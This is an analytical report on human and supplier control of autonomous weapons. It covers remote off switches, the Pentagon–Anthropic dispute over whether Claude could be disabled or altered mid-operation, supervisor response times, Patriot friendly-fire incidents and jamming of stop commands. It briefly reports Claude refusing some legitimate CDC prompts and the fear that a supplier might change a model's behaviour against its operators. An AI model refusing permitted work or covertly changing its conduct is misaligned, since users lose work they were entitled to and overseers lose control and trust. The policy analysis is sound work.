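The argument for a central authority is that a service may be reluctant to ground a weapon it has promoted and paid for. Two services may also own the same type of drone and disagree about whether to ground it. A soldier and a marine in the same area could then have drones with the same faulty software, but only one of them would have orders not to use it.

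One candidate for the central role is the single manager for unmanned systems across the Pentagon. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of this position. Another candidate is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Because it would build and sustain drones, it would have good reason to keep track of every one, but it would also have the same reluctance to ground them that critics see in the services.

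Several services fly the Osprey. One command could ground every variant, but the Air Force did not have to wait for that command before grounding its own aircraft. The Pentagon could adopt a similar compromise for drones by naming a lead organisation that could stop all use of a given type, while letting any service stop using its own drones sooner.

The three officials who approve autonomous weapons could act as a check on the lead organisation. Any one of them might be able to suspend a weapon's approval across the department, and all three would have to agree before units could use it again. This would sometimes take a sound weapon away from troops who needed it, so the troops would probably still need something like the Army's exception for urgent combat.

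## Contractors and supplier states that can disable a system

A military may lose the use of a weapon it wants to keep in service because a company or a foreign government controls something the weapon needs. Suppliers are outside the chain of command and have no authority to stop a system, but some can stop one within seconds, and many more can make one less useful over months.

### Off switches and dependencies

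A supplier has a true remote off switch if it can promptly stop a working system without the user's cooperation. A dependency takes effect more slowly, because the system keeps working after the supplier withdraws support but gets worse for lack of updates, data or parts. People often call both "kill switches", which makes the debate harder to follow.

A licence check stops software from starting without a valid licence, which it verifies by contacting the supplier's server or reading a stored expiry date. A cloud-hosted AI model runs on computers that the supplier or its partner controls, so closing the customer's account ends the service at once. Satellite companies can block a single terminal or a whole region.

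Mission data files tell an aircraft's sensors which signals belong to which enemy radar. Old files remain useful until the enemy changes its radars. The times below are rough, since they depend on the design and on how much the user has stockpiled:

| Route | What the supplier does | When it takes effect | Effect on a drone already in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shutdown command | Sends the signal | Seconds, if there is a link | Can stop it |
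| Licence check | Revokes the licence or lets it lapse | At the next check, often at start-up | Usually none |
| Cloud-hosted model | Closes the account | Seconds | None if the drone's software is on board |
| Satellite service | Blocks a terminal or an area | Seconds to minutes | Lost link |
| Updates and mission data | Stops sending them | Weeks to months | None |
| Spare parts | Stops shipping them | Weeks to years | None |

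Suppose the Army has 5,000 drones that hunt trucks, and their maker stops supporting them after a dispute with the Pentagon. If the software is on board and needs no licence check, all 5,000 can still fly at first. But the enemy may change its jamming within a few months, and without updates more of the drones will fail.

If the control link runs through a commercial satellite, the satellite company can act much faster by cutting the link. But the operator can then no longer abort an attack, and the drone does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses the link. A company that cuts service to prevent an attack could therefore make that attack harder to stop.

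### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the clearest case of a system that its supplier can shut off. Ukrainian forces have relied on it since February 2022 to communicate and to control drones.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection. A year later, Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account.

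In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the public evidence for a deliberate shutdown consists of these anonymous accounts. SpaceX's ability to decide where the service works is not in dispute.

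SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. That June the Pentagon announced a contract to provide Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government, as a customer, more say over the service.

SpaceX's ability to disable Starlink terminals has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026, the company worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block unregistered terminals because Russian forces had been mounting smuggled ones on their drones.

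A supplier can also disable a system without meaning to. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, reported that the service was down along the entire front.

### The F-35 and its buyers

Foreign buyers of the F-35, a crewed American fighter, worry that the supplier could disable their aircraft, as do units that fly imported drones. In March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence for about a week. Some European politicians then asked whether Washington could also switch off the jets it had sold their countries.

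A spokesman for the German sensor company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the F-35 kill switch was more than a rumour, although he thought withholding mission data would be an easier way to ground the jets. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned buying the F-35, citing possible limits on maintenance and parts. Canada began reviewing its order for 88 of the jets.

The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied on 18 March 2025 that "there is no kill switch" and that existing agreements ensured every operator could sustain and fly its aircraft. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, also saw no sign of such a switch, and no public evidence contradicts them.

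The reply is less reassuring about buyers' dependence on the United States. They rely on American software updates, a shared pool of spare parts and, in most cases, mission data from laboratories in the United States. The agreements are supposed to keep these supplies coming, but buyers worried that a future American government might not honour them. Israel is a partial exception, because it negotiated the right to add its own electronics and do more of its own maintenance.

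Losing a supplier does not always ground a fleet quickly. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by taking parts from others and buying more on the black market. The F-35 depends much more on software, so it might not hold up as well without its supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was partly about whether an AI supplier can switch off a model it has supplied. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a weapon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of each side's case.

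Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits were based on how the models behave and fail, not on second-guessing how the department conducts operations.

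Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March 2026 he designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude it from sensitive systems.

The Pentagon's case rested on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

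Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Such a requirement would give a company a say during an operation even if it had no technical means of disabling the system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

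Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on the department's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The limits existed only in the contract. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

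The government did not rebut the evidence about access. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". On the evidence in court, Anthropic did not have a remote off switch for Claude on military systems.

The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because each new Claude model completely replaces the old one and nobody can fully inspect a language model, so a hidden flaw might survive testing. Anthropic pointed out that the department and cloud providers test every new model before approving it for operational use. Judge Lin noted in the order that many other software vendors could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would.

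A model can also fail its users without deliberate interference by the supplier. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A military user could face similar refusals during a task.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had two designations to challenge, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Lin provisionally blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it due process and had not met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

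The second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

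On 25 September, the court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

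On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

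The dispute also suggests how dependent the department had become on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that in March the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If Anthropic had stopped supplying new models, the department would probably have had a similar problem, with less notice.

### What section 2(c) demands

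Three months after the designation, President Trump put the Pentagon's demand into National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, "disable or degrade", or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel need for their missions. The same sentence includes the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but it is unclear how much of the list this phrase qualifies.

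The words on government knowledge and approval may qualify only "materially modify", in which case a supplier must have no ability to disable a system, even with permission. Or they may qualify the whole list, so that a supplier can have a switch if the government knows about it and approves its use. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes the second view in an assessment written with Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

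The difference would matter if the truck-hunting drones began attacking buses. The quickest way to withdraw all 5,000 might be for the manufacturer to disable the faulty software remotely at the Army's request, but the strict reading would forbid the manufacturer from having that ability. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's rule that engineers must be able to correct weapons quickly, since anyone who can send a repair can usually send something harmful too. The second reading is therefore more sensible.

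Section 2(c) covers AI systems, a term the memorandum does not define. The term clearly includes a drone's targeting software. A satellite link might count as part of the system, but a spare propeller almost certainly would not. The section instructs agencies, and another part of the memorandum states that the memorandum creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### What a contract can and cannot do

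Agencies are to carry out section 2(c) of the national security memorandum "through contractual clauses or other means". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

The Army could require a permanent licence for the drones and software that runs without contacting the manufacturer. It could also have the drones accept only updates digitally signed with a key the government holds, so that the manufacturer could write an update but not install it by itself. A third party could keep a copy of the source code and release it to the Army if the manufacturer went bankrupt or stopped supporting the drones. Standard federal contracts already require companies to keep working during many kinds of contract dispute.

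The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for national security reasons. But if a company has withheld updates, ending its contract would leave the Army without them permanently, unless someone else can write them. The memorandum therefore also directs agencies to bring in AI models from several vendors.

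A contract cannot physically stop a company from breaching it. If a satellite operator cuts service during an attack, a court may award damages months later, but the troops will already have lost their link. A contract also cannot reveal a hidden function in the software or prevent an accidental outage like Starlink's. If a supplier's home government bans exports, the supplier will normally comply and leave its customer to seek compensation.

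The government can sometimes compel a domestic company to keep supplying it. Before the designation, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. That threat would have little effect on a foreign supplier.

### A safeguard or a vulnerability

The best argument for letting suppliers stop a system is that, like the safety officer on a test range, they are outside the team running the mission and may be more willing to end it. They may also understand the system's faults better than its users do. Supplier states may want this power so they can restrain a buyer who uses the weapons against civilians.

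Suppliers usually know very little about the attacks they could stop by disabling a system. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. SpaceX can locate a terminal but cannot tell from its location whether the drone carrying it is about to hit a truck or a bus. Cutting service to an area also cuts off troops who are calling for medical help over the same network. An enemy who gained access to the supplier's shutdown controls could also use them.

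Suppliers are better placed to set limits before delivery than to intervene during a mission. A company that openly refuses to sell a model for autonomous weapons gives the military a chance to buy another. Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" is stronger when the military already depends on the product and cannot replace it quickly, which is a good reason to settle the terms early.

Withholding updates or parts with several months' notice is a more reasonable response to misuse than a sudden shutdown, because it gives both sides time to argue and the user time to find another supplier. But it cannot protect people on a bus that a drone is about to hit, who still need someone in the chain of command to act.

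American allies might fairly ask for the same protection that Washington wants from its own vendors. They can stockpile parts and prepare more of their own mission data, but this costs money and few can do it for every system they import. Many will probably accept the risk because the American equipment is better than the alternatives.

Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on national security AI. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would set some of them. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have to report models that have been stolen or tampered with within 72 hours, and security flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. The bill does not restrict a contractor's power to disable a system.

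The bill would also require the people accountable for a high-risk AI system to have the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or deactivate it, "as appropriate to the application". A military that had to ask its supplier to switch a system off might not meet that standard. The supplier could keep its own off switch as long as the military also had one.

Gillibrand's bill would reduce the need for companies to set their own limits. It would restrict AI surveillance of people in the United States and prohibit most autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The truck-hunting drone fits none of the exceptions, so the Pentagon could field it only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming it. These limits are close to the two that Anthropic tried to keep in its contract, but Congress would set them and they would apply to every software supplier.

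## Whether a supervisor can intervene in time

A supervisor with the authority to stop a weapon and a working link to it can still act too late. The weapon has to report what it is about to do, and the supervisor has to notice the report, understand it, decide and send an order to stop. The weapon then has to carry out the order before it reaches the target.

Any of these steps can use up the time available to intervene. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe a test of a robot swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones began dropping out of the air in high wind almost immediately after a launch at 13:31, but the commander's display was not receiving their positions. The commander restored the feed about four minutes later and began ordering the drones home at 13:37. Most of the delay passed before the commander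 had the information needed to make a decision.

Supervisors have difficulty noticing problems because they spend so much time watching nothing go wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an Army general who described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who spent decades studying Patriot for the Army, considers it unrealistic to expect people in this job to stay vigilant for long periods.

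### One supervisor, twenty drones

Suppose the imaginary truck-hunting drone detects a target 600 metres away. At 30 metres per second, it reaches the target in 20 seconds. It alerts its supervisor on detection and attacks unless the supervisor aborts. The supervisor takes 15 seconds to examine the picture and decide, which leaves five seconds for the order to travel and the drone to turn away.

The 15 seconds is a reasonable assumption. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft from a few simple features.

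If the supervisor has several drones, an alert may arrive while they are still dealing with an earlier one. The average wait depends on the load, which is the share of time the supervisor is busy:

mean wait = load × handling time / (2 × (1 − load))

This formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, each takes the same time to handle, and one supervisor takes them in order.

If ten drones each raise one alert every ten minutes on average, the supervisor gets an average of one alert a minute and spends 15 seconds handling it. The load is 0.25, so the mean wait is 0.25 × 15 / (2 × 0.75), or 2.5 seconds, and the average time from alert to decision is 17.5 seconds. With twenty drones, the load is 0.5, the mean wait is 7.5 seconds and the average decision comes after 22.5 seconds, which is too late.

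| Drones | Load | Average wait | Average time from alert to decision | Share of decisions that take over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.2 s | 15.2 s | 2% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 1.1 s | 16.1 s | 9% |
| 10 | 25% | 2.5 s | 17.5 s | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 7.5 s | 22.5 s | 41% |
| 30 | 75% | 22.5 s | 37.5 s | 68% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

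With ten drones, nearly one decision in five comes too late, even though the average looks safe. With twenty, the supervisor is idle half the time, so a commander who looked only at workload might think the job was manageable.

Real conditions would probably be worse. If some alerts took much longer than others, the average wait could easily double. With ten drones, the wait would then be five seconds, so the average decision would come just as the drone hit its target.

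Alerts also tend to arrive together. If a convoy of buses drives into the search box and five drones detect it at once, a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to decide about each drone will make only the first decision in time. A single order that stops every drone near the convoy would work much better than five separate aborts.

Speeding up the supervisor's decisions helps more than reducing the number of drones. If the supervisor could handle each alert in 7.5 seconds, the average time to a decision with twenty drones would fall to under nine seconds. But a hurried supervisor may simply agree with the machine.

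### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. American units fired on 11 targets, and Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18 percent of their engagements were against their own side.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault and did not respond to the battery's query. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

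The Patriot crew had three times as long as the supervisor in the drone example, but little information to act on. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

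The battery may not have been in automatic mode. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, but according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode. The mode may not have mattered much, because a semi-automatic system behaves almost like an automatic one if its crew approves whatever the computer recommends.

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders tried to add a human check before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be launched until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

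Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18.

This safeguard failed because the officer either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, so an order meant to buy time had the effect of an order to fire.

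The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board later found that the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this finding hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F-18. Hawley's objection is persuasive because an officer who has not realised that anything is wrong has no reason to send an abort command.

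Coalition flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate could make a large share of the crews' alarms false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with the nine engagements of real missiles. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount.

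The board recommended giving operators more control. A 2003 Army briefing had urged crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

More human control, however, risked delaying the response to real attacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Some Iraqi missiles took only three or four minutes to arrive, and Hawley writes that getting permission in that time was often impractical. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

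Even when a person makes the decision to fire, there may not be enough time to correct a mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025). The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but Seck writes that it was too late to use it by the time commanders saw the danger.

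According to the defence publisher Janes, the Navy partly blamed the mistake on a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, which roughly means that colleagues did not challenge it firmly enough. Training people to speak up might therefore help more than adding another abort button.

### When people follow bad advice

The Patriot crews' trust in their system is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is unusual because it measured this bias among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the shape of each aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

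The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

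The result suggests that military training may help, though the study cannot separate training from everything else that distinguishes cadets. About one in twelve pieces of wrong advice still changed a cadet's answer.

Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. These descriptions gave no clue to the accuracy of the advice, because Kahn and colleagues had chosen at random whether it was right, yet the researchers see the difference as well-calibrated trust. The cadets' trust, like that of the Patriot crews, was only as reliable as what they had been told about the system.

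More accurate machines do not necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The supervisor of a drone that rarely mistakes a bus for a truck may therefore be less likely to notice when it does.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. In the experiment, both groups did not switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the totals suggest that it includes people who already had the right answer.

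The experiment did not test what happens when a system raises no alert. If a drone classifies a bus as a truck with high confidence, a supervisor who relies on alerts may never check it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The Fort Campbell test was the last field exercise of OFFSET. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme to develop swarms for use in cities. Two commanders mostly took turns directing ground robots and small drones through a virtual-reality headset. They often had more than 100 vehicles, some simulated.

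Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate and speech. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates showed overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The researchers conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

The study supports a narrower conclusion about stopping weapons because it measured how busy the commanders were and whether they could carry out missions, but not how quickly they caught a mistaken target. Having spare time doesn't ensure timely decisions, since the supervisor in the drone example is idle half the time and still makes 41 percent of decisions too late. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so ordinary soldiers might find it harder to use.

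The overload was also uneven, and its longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander struggled with communications failures. In that time, a dozen of the imaginary drones could detect and hit their targets one after another.

The commanders managed so many robots by giving orders to groups. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback choosing a play. A commander could send a group to survey a building, for example, and leave the software to choose the robots and their routes.

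*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. But commanding a group is much easier than checking what each member is about to attack. An operator can launch 100 drones with one order, but would need 25 minutes to decide on each drone's target separately at 15 seconds per decision.

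The OFFSET commanders had trouble when they needed to pick out individual vehicles. One described feeling "red lined" when forced to do so continually. On one shift, this commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people on the ground. A supervisor trying to find the one drone diving towards a bus would face a similar problem and have less time to solve it.

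The interface did let a commander stop a single vehicle from a menu or end a whole group's task, which would avoid the search.

### Limits set before launch

States that favour autonomous weapons can reply that nobody needs to supervise every shot, because limits on area, time and target type prevent some of the attacks a supervisor would otherwise have to stop. These limits are useful whether or not the supervisor has a working link to the weapon.

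The argument is strong when the limits themselves exclude almost everything the weapon should not hit and conditions are unlikely to change before the attack. Defence against ballistic missiles often nearly meets both requirements. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth. Even Hawley, who doubts that people can supervise automation reliably, accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because a supervisor who interferes too much could let missiles through.

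The truck-hunting drone could meet the same standard in a closed military area with no civilian road, if its commander had checked the area shortly before launch. Tighter limits would also make the remaining supervision easier. If they halved the number of alerts, a supervisor with twenty drones would have no more work than one with ten had before the change, and the average time to a decision would fall back to 17.5 seconds.

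Limits fail when they describe the target too broadly. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on many types from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot it down had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

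A limit on target type also cannot correct a false sensor reading. The F-18's crew died because Patriot detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. And limits set before launch cannot account for a ceasefire that begins afterwards.

Some limits would still protect people better than a supervisor could. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If Patriot crews had been under orders not to fire into such a corridor, a Tornado inside it would have been safe even if nobody recognised the aircraft. But an enemy who discovered the corridor could use it too.

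Where limits cannot keep civilians out of the search box, a force can make each drone circle until a supervisor approves the attack. If the supervisor decides too late, the drone misses a truck instead of hitting a bus full of people, although it uses fuel and may be easier to shoot down while it waits. Otherwise the force has to give each supervisor far fewer drones. If a supervisor has 20 seconds to act on an alert and each alert takes 15 seconds to handle, they can supervise only three drones and still decide in time on about 95 percent of alerts.

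## Getting a stop command through jamming

A supervisor who decides in time to call off an attack still needs a signal to reach the drone. Jamming is one of the main defences against drones, and a jammer that protects trucks from an attack also blocks the order to stop it.

### How noise hides a command

A drone's receiver picks up the operator's signal along with other transmissions and noise from its own circuits. It can read a command only if the command is strong enough compared with everything else. Engineers express this ratio in decibels, where 10 decibels means ten times as strong, 20 means a hundred times and 30 means a thousand times.

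A jammer adds noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the command. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer who compares the drone's signal to a song. He says his unit can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener struggles to follow the first.

Spread spectrum makes a signal harder to jam. Suppose the operator's radio turns each bit of a command into 1,000 short pulses, in a secret pattern that the drone also has. The drone's receiver compares the incoming signal with the pattern and adds up the result. The command's pulses all add in the same direction, while the jammer's noise mostly cancels out. This makes the command 1,000 times stronger relative to the jamming, a gain of 30 decibels.

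Even then, the command has to be clearly stronger than the remaining noise. The examples below assume a 10-decibel margin. Both figures vary among real radios.

### When the command gets through

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator and the jammer have equal power and identical antennas, the comparison at the drone depends only on how far away each of them is:

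jamming to signal = (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

The imaginary truck-hunting drone is 40 km from its operator. If the jammer is 4 km from the drone, the operator is ten times farther away, so the jamming arrives 100 times (20 decibels) stronger than the command. The 30 decibels of gain make the command 10 decibels stronger than the jamming, which is just enough.

If the jammer is 1 km from the drone, its signal arrives 32 decibels stronger than the operator's command, and the command fails. A relay 5 km from the drone that repeats the command at the same power cuts the difference to 14 decibels and restores the link.

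| Source of the command | Distance to jammer | Jammer's lead on arrival | Command's lead after 30 dB of gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 40 km away | 4 km | 20 dB | 10 dB | Just gets through |
| Operator, 40 km away | 1 km | 32 dB | −2 dB | Fails |
| Relay, 5 km away | 1 km | 14 dB | 16 dB | Gets through |
| Relay, 5 km away | 500 m | 20 dB | 10 dB | Just gets through |

Under these assumptions, the command gets through as long as the jammer's distance from the drone is at least a tenth of the sender's. The enemy can make the same calculation. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a manual on jamming, explains how planners can calculate the minimum power a jammer needs and how far from the target receiver they can place it.

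The drone's movement makes this worse, because the enemy often puts jammers close to the target and the drone flies toward them. Suppose one of the trucks carries a jammer. Without a relay, the drone stops receiving commands 4 km from the truck, and at 30 metres per second it flies for another 2 minutes and 13 seconds before it hits.

With the relay, the link lasts until the drone is 500 metres from the jammer. In the previous section's example, the drone detected its target at 600 metres, and its supervisor needed 15 seconds to decide. The link would fail about three seconds after the alert. By the time the supervisor decided, the drone would be only 150 metres from the jammer. For an order to get through at that distance, the relay would have to be within 1.5 km of the drone or transmit with about 11 times the power.

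### Terrain, antennas and power

The simple formula leaves out each transmitter's power, the strength of each antenna in the relevant direction, and losses, all of which can matter more than distance. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* gives a fuller version that includes them.

Raising the transmitter's power helps less than one might expect. An operator facing the jammer at 1 km would need 16 times the power to get the command through. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes raising the power as the most direct remedy. It suits stop commands fairly well because the operator's transmitter can run on a generator, while the drone has only its battery. But the enemy can also raise the jammer's power, and a jammer with 100 times the operator's power could block the command from 40 km away.

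A stronger transmitter is also easier for the enemy to find. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, Molloy recommends keeping ground stations and antennas away from drone crews, because the equipment's signals make it a target.

A directional antenna concentrates the operator's power on the drone. If it makes the signal 100 times stronger in that direction, the jammer at 1 km is 12 decibels stronger than the operator's signal instead of 32, well within what the receiver can handle. The operator has to know roughly where the drone is and keep the antenna pointed at it.

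A hill between the jammer and the drone protects the link, but a hill between the operator and the drone can cut it even without jamming. On flat ground, the curve of the earth can also block the link. If the operator's antenna is on a 10-metre mast 40 km away, the drone drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 43 metres. In a 10-degree dive, it would spend its last eight seconds below that height.

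*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes this problem from experience. FPV (first-person view) drones are small aircraft that an operator flies through video goggles, usually straight into a target. Operators up to 10 km away began losing their connection as the drone approached the ground. Some made the drone climb, aimed it at the target and relied on momentum after they lost control. An abort order sent after that would have had no effect.

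### Why a stop command is easier to send than video

A stop command needs only 32 bytes, or 256 bits, to identify the drone, give the order and prove who sent it. Video needs millions of bits every second, so the transmitter can put much less energy into each bit.

Suppose the radio can send 10 million pulses per second. If it sends a command at 10,000 bits per second, each bit gets 1,000 pulses, which gives the 30 decibels of gain assumed above. The command takes 26 thousandths of a second to send. Video at two million bits per second gets five pulses per bit, or 7 decibels of gain. On that link, a jammer as powerful as the video's transmitter could ruin the picture from 57 km away, but would have to be within 4 km to block the command.

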